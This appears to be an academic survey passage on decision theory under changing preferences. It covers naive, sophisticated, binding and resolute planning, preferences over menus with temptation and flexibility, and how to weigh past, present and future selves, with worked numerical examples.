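Suppose the agent with the apple formula has three options today. She can accept 11 apples tomorrow, sign a contract for 19 apples the day after tomorrow, or wait and choose tomorrow between 10 apples that day and 20 the next. Tomorrow she will prefer the 10, because the 20 will be worth only 6.67 to her.

| Planner | What she does | Result | Value today | Value tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
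| Naive | Keeps her options open, expecting to wait, but gives in | 10 apples tomorrow | 3.33 | 10 |
| Sophisticated, without a contract | Foresees giving in and accepts the early offer | 11 apples tomorrow | 3.67 | 11 |
| Binding | Signs the contract | 19 apples the day after | 3.80 | 6.33 |
| Resolute | Keeps her options open and waits | 20 apples the day after | 4.00 | 6.67 |

The naive planner gets the worst result by today's standards, and tomorrow she will also wish she had accepted the 11 apples. Strotz calls such people "spendthrifts". Naivety can also be partial. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) allows for agents who overestimate how patient they will be, and finds that this makes reversals stronger.

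The sophisticated planner takes her later choices as given and plans around them. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes this as a game between the agent's selves at different times, in which each self correctly predicts what the later ones will do. Her later choices do not surprise her, but she gives up the 20 apples because she predicts that she would not wait for them.

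An agent who correctly predicts her later choices can still follow a plan that she considers bad at every stage. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, for example, counts today's utility in full and multiplies utility D days from now by βδᴰ. Let β be 0.5 and δ be 1. On each of five nights, the agent can stay up late, which raises her utility by 3 that day and lowers it by 4 the next. Staying up tonight is always worth 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 to her, so a sophisticated planner stays up all five nights. But on the first day, each of the four later nights is worth 0.5 × (3 − 4) = −0.5, so staying up every night is worth 1 less than never staying up. On later days the difference is larger, because she is also tired from the night before. Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, shows that sophisticated consumption plans have the same defect under hyperbolic discounting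 (the kind in the apple formula), since some other plan is better by the standards of every self.

Sophistication does not always change what people do. Robert Pollak showed in 1968 that naive and sophisticated savers behave identically if their utility is the logarithm of consumption. Suppose such an agent has 120 euros for three days and again discounts everything after today by half. The naive planner spends 60 and plans to spend 30 on each of the other days, but on the second day she revises her plan, spending 40 and leaving 20. The sophisticated planner foresees that she will spend 40 and then 20, and still spends 60 on the first day. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* studies cases where tastes change but nobody revises the plan, and derives tests for them in the style of Afriat.

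Binding gives the agent a better result than sophistication alone, though she gives up an apple to bind herself. Strotz took his salary in twelve instalments rather than nine, forgoing interest he could have used. He thought people would bind themselves more often if they were sure of their future tastes and opportunities. For instance, if the agent learns tomorrow that she needs food at once, the contract will leave her with nothing to eat until the next day.

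### Why a later self might comply

The resolute planner gets the most apples and pays no fee. But tomorrow she has to choose 20 apples that will be worth 6.67 to her over 10 apples that will be worth 10. Strotz thought it irrational to follow a plan merely because it used to be the best one. Defenders of resolute choice therefore have to explain why the later self should comply with the earlier plan. Resolute choice also serves as a defence against money pumps.

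*Advice for the Steady* (Thoma 2017) examines two kinds of argument. According to two-tier arguments, the agent should follow the best general strategy, even when a single choice it requires goes against her preferences. For example, someone who resists staying up late does better over five days than someone who always gives in. Cooperation arguments treat the agent's selves at different times like people in a prisoner's dilemma, who would all be better off if each made a small sacrifice.

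Thoma argues that both fail if the agent's preferences are the standard of rational action. On the fifth night the agent has already benefited from her earlier restraint. Going to bed early would leave her 1 worse off by her present standards, and there are no later nights on which she could benefit in return. If she foresees this on the fourth night, she cannot expect restraint on the fifth in return for going to bed early, and the same reasoning applies to the nights before.

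She proposes judging actions by the agent's more basic desires instead. A tempted agent's preferences may misrepresent these desires, such as the desire to be healthy and rested. Resisting temptation is then the best way to satisfy them, so no special argument for following plans is needed. This is a convincing account of many ordinary temptations, but it gives someone whose basic desires have also changed no reason to follow the plan.

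### Preferences over menus

Even an agent who can resist temptation may find resisting unpleasant, and so may prefer having only a salad available to choosing the same salad over a hamburger. Shefrin thinks the evidence supports the model that he and Richard Thaler published in 1981 better than the game between successive selves. In their model, a far-sighted "planner" and a short-sighted "doer" are in conflict at the same moment.

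A ranking of meals cannot represent this preference, because she eats the salad in both cases. The modeller therefore has to rank the menus from which the agent will choose later. This ordering is much larger, since ten meals form 1,023 non-empty menus. For an agent who foresees no change or temptation, the extra comparisons add no information, because each menu is as good as its best item.

In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) models an agent who does not know what she will want. His key axiom requires every menu to be at least as good as any smaller menu drawn from it. Suppose she is equally likely to want the salad or the hamburger at lunchtime, and a meal is worth 10 if she wants it and 4 if she doesn't. A menu with only one of the meals is worth 7 on average, but a menu with both is worth 10, because she can choose once she knows which she wants.

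We cannot tell from an agent's rankings of menus how likely she thinks each future taste is, for the same reason that we could not separate Ada's and Bea's beliefs from their tastes using their bets on the weather. Sadowski (2013) addresses this problem in *Contingent preference for flexibility* by letting the agent's choice of menu depend on observable events.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, model an agent who may prefer a smaller menu. Their key axiom is Set Betweenness: if menu A is at least as good as menu B, then the combined menu is at most as good as A and at least as good as B. Together with completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, it is equivalent to valuing each menu A at

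U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y range over the options in A. Here u measures how good an option is if it is the only one available, and v measures how tempting it is. The agent chooses the option with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the difference between the v of the most tempting option and the v of the one she chooses.

Let u be 10 for the salad and 4 for the hamburger, and let v be 0 for the salad and 3 for the hamburger. The salad alone is worth 10 and the hamburger alone 4. The menu with both is worth max(10 + 0, 4 + 3) − 3 = 7, because she eats the salad but loses 3 by resisting the hamburger. If v were 8 for the hamburger, she would give in and the menu would be worth 4.

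Gul and Pesendorfer stress that this agent's preferences do not change between morning and lunchtime, so removing the hamburger makes her unambiguously better off. In Strotz's model, removing an option that the later self would choose makes that self worse off, so the modeller has to decide which self's loss matters more.

Set Betweenness rules out some plausible kinds of temptation. If a hamburger and a cake are harder to resist together than separately, a menu of salad, hamburger and cake may be worse than both a menu of salad and hamburger and a menu of salad and cake. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge such cases and exclude them for simplicity. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) challenge the use of the axiom to identify which preferences temptation can explain.

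An agent may also prefer a smaller menu because her preferences are incomplete. Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2020), in *On the aversion to incomplete preferences*, model an agent who dislikes facing options that she cannot rank and does not expect to be able to rank later. If x and y are two such options, she prefers a menu with only x, or one with only y, to a menu with both. Gul and Pesendorfer's model of temptation rules out this pattern, because in it a menu with both options is always at least as good as at least one of the two options alone.

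| Agent | How she ranks the menus {x}, {y} and {x, y} |
|---|---|
| Prefers x and expects no change or temptation | {x} ∼ {x, y} ≻ {y} |
| Unsure which she will want | {x, y} above both {x} and {y} |
| Tempted by y but able to resist | {x} ≻ {x, y} ≻ {y} |
| Tempted by y and unable to resist | {x} ≻ {x, y} ∼ {y} |
| Dislikes facing a gap between x and y | Both {x} and {y} above {x, y} |

Arlegi and colleagues also distinguish agents who dislike being unable to rank any two options on a menu from those who mind only when they might choose those options. A vegetarian of the second kind would not mind a menu with both chicken and turkey, even if she could not rank them, but might dislike having to choose between two vegetarian dishes she could not rank.

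### Whose preferences should count

Strotz described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals". But he would let people bind themselves to a savings plan if it started a couple of years later, because when choosing that far ahead they can compare dates without favouring the present. This is a sensible remedy for impatience, but it does not help an agent whose values will change, since even her most patient judgement today reflects her current values.

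An agent may not even know what her new values will be. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul discusses experiences, such as becoming a parent, in which someone learns what something is like and her core preferences change. Kreps's agent can list the tastes she may have at lunchtime, but Paul argues that a prospective parent cannot assign a utility to parenthood, because she cannot imagine it accurately and statistics about other parents are too coarse for her to predict how she will experience it. Paul proposes that she instead ask how much she values discovering what parenthood is like.

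The main objection is that one can estimate the value of an experience without knowing how it feels. Richard Pettigrew suggests using other people's testimony. If 40 per cent of similar people value parenthood at 2 and 60 per cent value it at 4, its expected value is 3.2. Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli add that the unknown value of the experience may not affect which choice is better. Suppose a partner's wishes count for 40 per cent and favour having a child, finances count for 35 per cent and favour neither choice, and the experience counts for 25 per cent. Having a child then scores at least 0.4 + 0.175 = 0.575, and remaining childless at most 0.175 + 0.25 = 0.425. This calculation works only if becoming a parent would not change the weights, which Paul's examples make doubtful.

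Even an agent who knows how she will change has to decide which preferences to follow. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves. Suppose someone is buying a holiday home for life. She loved the mountains as a child, prefers the beach now and is sure that she will prefer the mountains again in ten years:

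| Self | Weight | Beach | Mountains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 0.1 | 3 | 7 |
| Present | 0.6 | 8 | 4 |
| Future | 0.3 | 4 | 9 |
| Weighted average | | 6.3 | 5.8 |

She should buy the home by the beach. If the weights of her present and future selves were 0.5 and 0.4, the averages would be 5.9 for the beach and 6.3 for the mountains, and she should choose the mountains.

Pettigrew bases the weights partly on how closely each self is connected to the present one, for example through shared memories and values. He gives past selves some weight because the agent benefits from their sacrifices. But the answer also depends on the scale of each self's utilities. Doubling the future self's utilities to 8 and 18 leaves that self's preferences unchanged but changes the averages to 7.5 for the beach and 8.5 for the mountains. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs objects that ordinary cardinal utilities cannot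 be compared between selves. This is the most serious difficulty for the proposal, because even perfect knowledge of each self's preferences over lotteries would not remove it.

*Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation* (Ertemel, 2026) avoids numbers by asking only how a person's choices may change if she thinks harder about later consequences. The model gives her a "Now" ranking and a "Hereafter" ranking of the options, labels that come partly from an application to Islamic economics. Both rankings stay fixed, but her overall ranking may change. If she reverses her overall ranking of two options, the one she comes to prefer must have the better later consequences.

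For example, suppose someone would rather spend a bonus on a holiday than pay it into a cheap pension fund, and prefers the cheap fund to an expensive one. The cheap fund has the best later consequences and the holiday the worst. After reflection, she may keep her ranking, move the cheap fund to the top or move the holiday to the bottom. The other three strict rankings are impossible because they put the expensive fund above the cheap one. If she reflects in several stages, each with more emphasis on later consequences, she never returns to an option she has abandoned. Ertemel's model restricts how her choices can change but does not determine whether she should change them. Ertemel also cites recent work by Till Grüne-Yanoff on when an agent should finish forming her preferences relative to acting.

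Isaacs holds that only the agent's present beliefs and utilities matter. On this time-slice view, the buyer should choose the beach, which she now values at 8, over the mountains, which she values at 4. The view needs no weights or common scale, and it fits the idea that rational agents take the best means to the ends they actually have. It also lets her consider her future preferences if she now cares about satisfying them.

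The main objection to the time-slice view is that it doesn't require her to care about her future preferences. If she dislikes the thought of coming to prefer the mountains, she could save too little ever to afford a home there. In ten years she would be stuck with a home she no longer wants, and on this view her earlier choice would still have been rational. Pettigrew's method would count her future self's loss against that choice, but only after someone had settled the weights and the scale.
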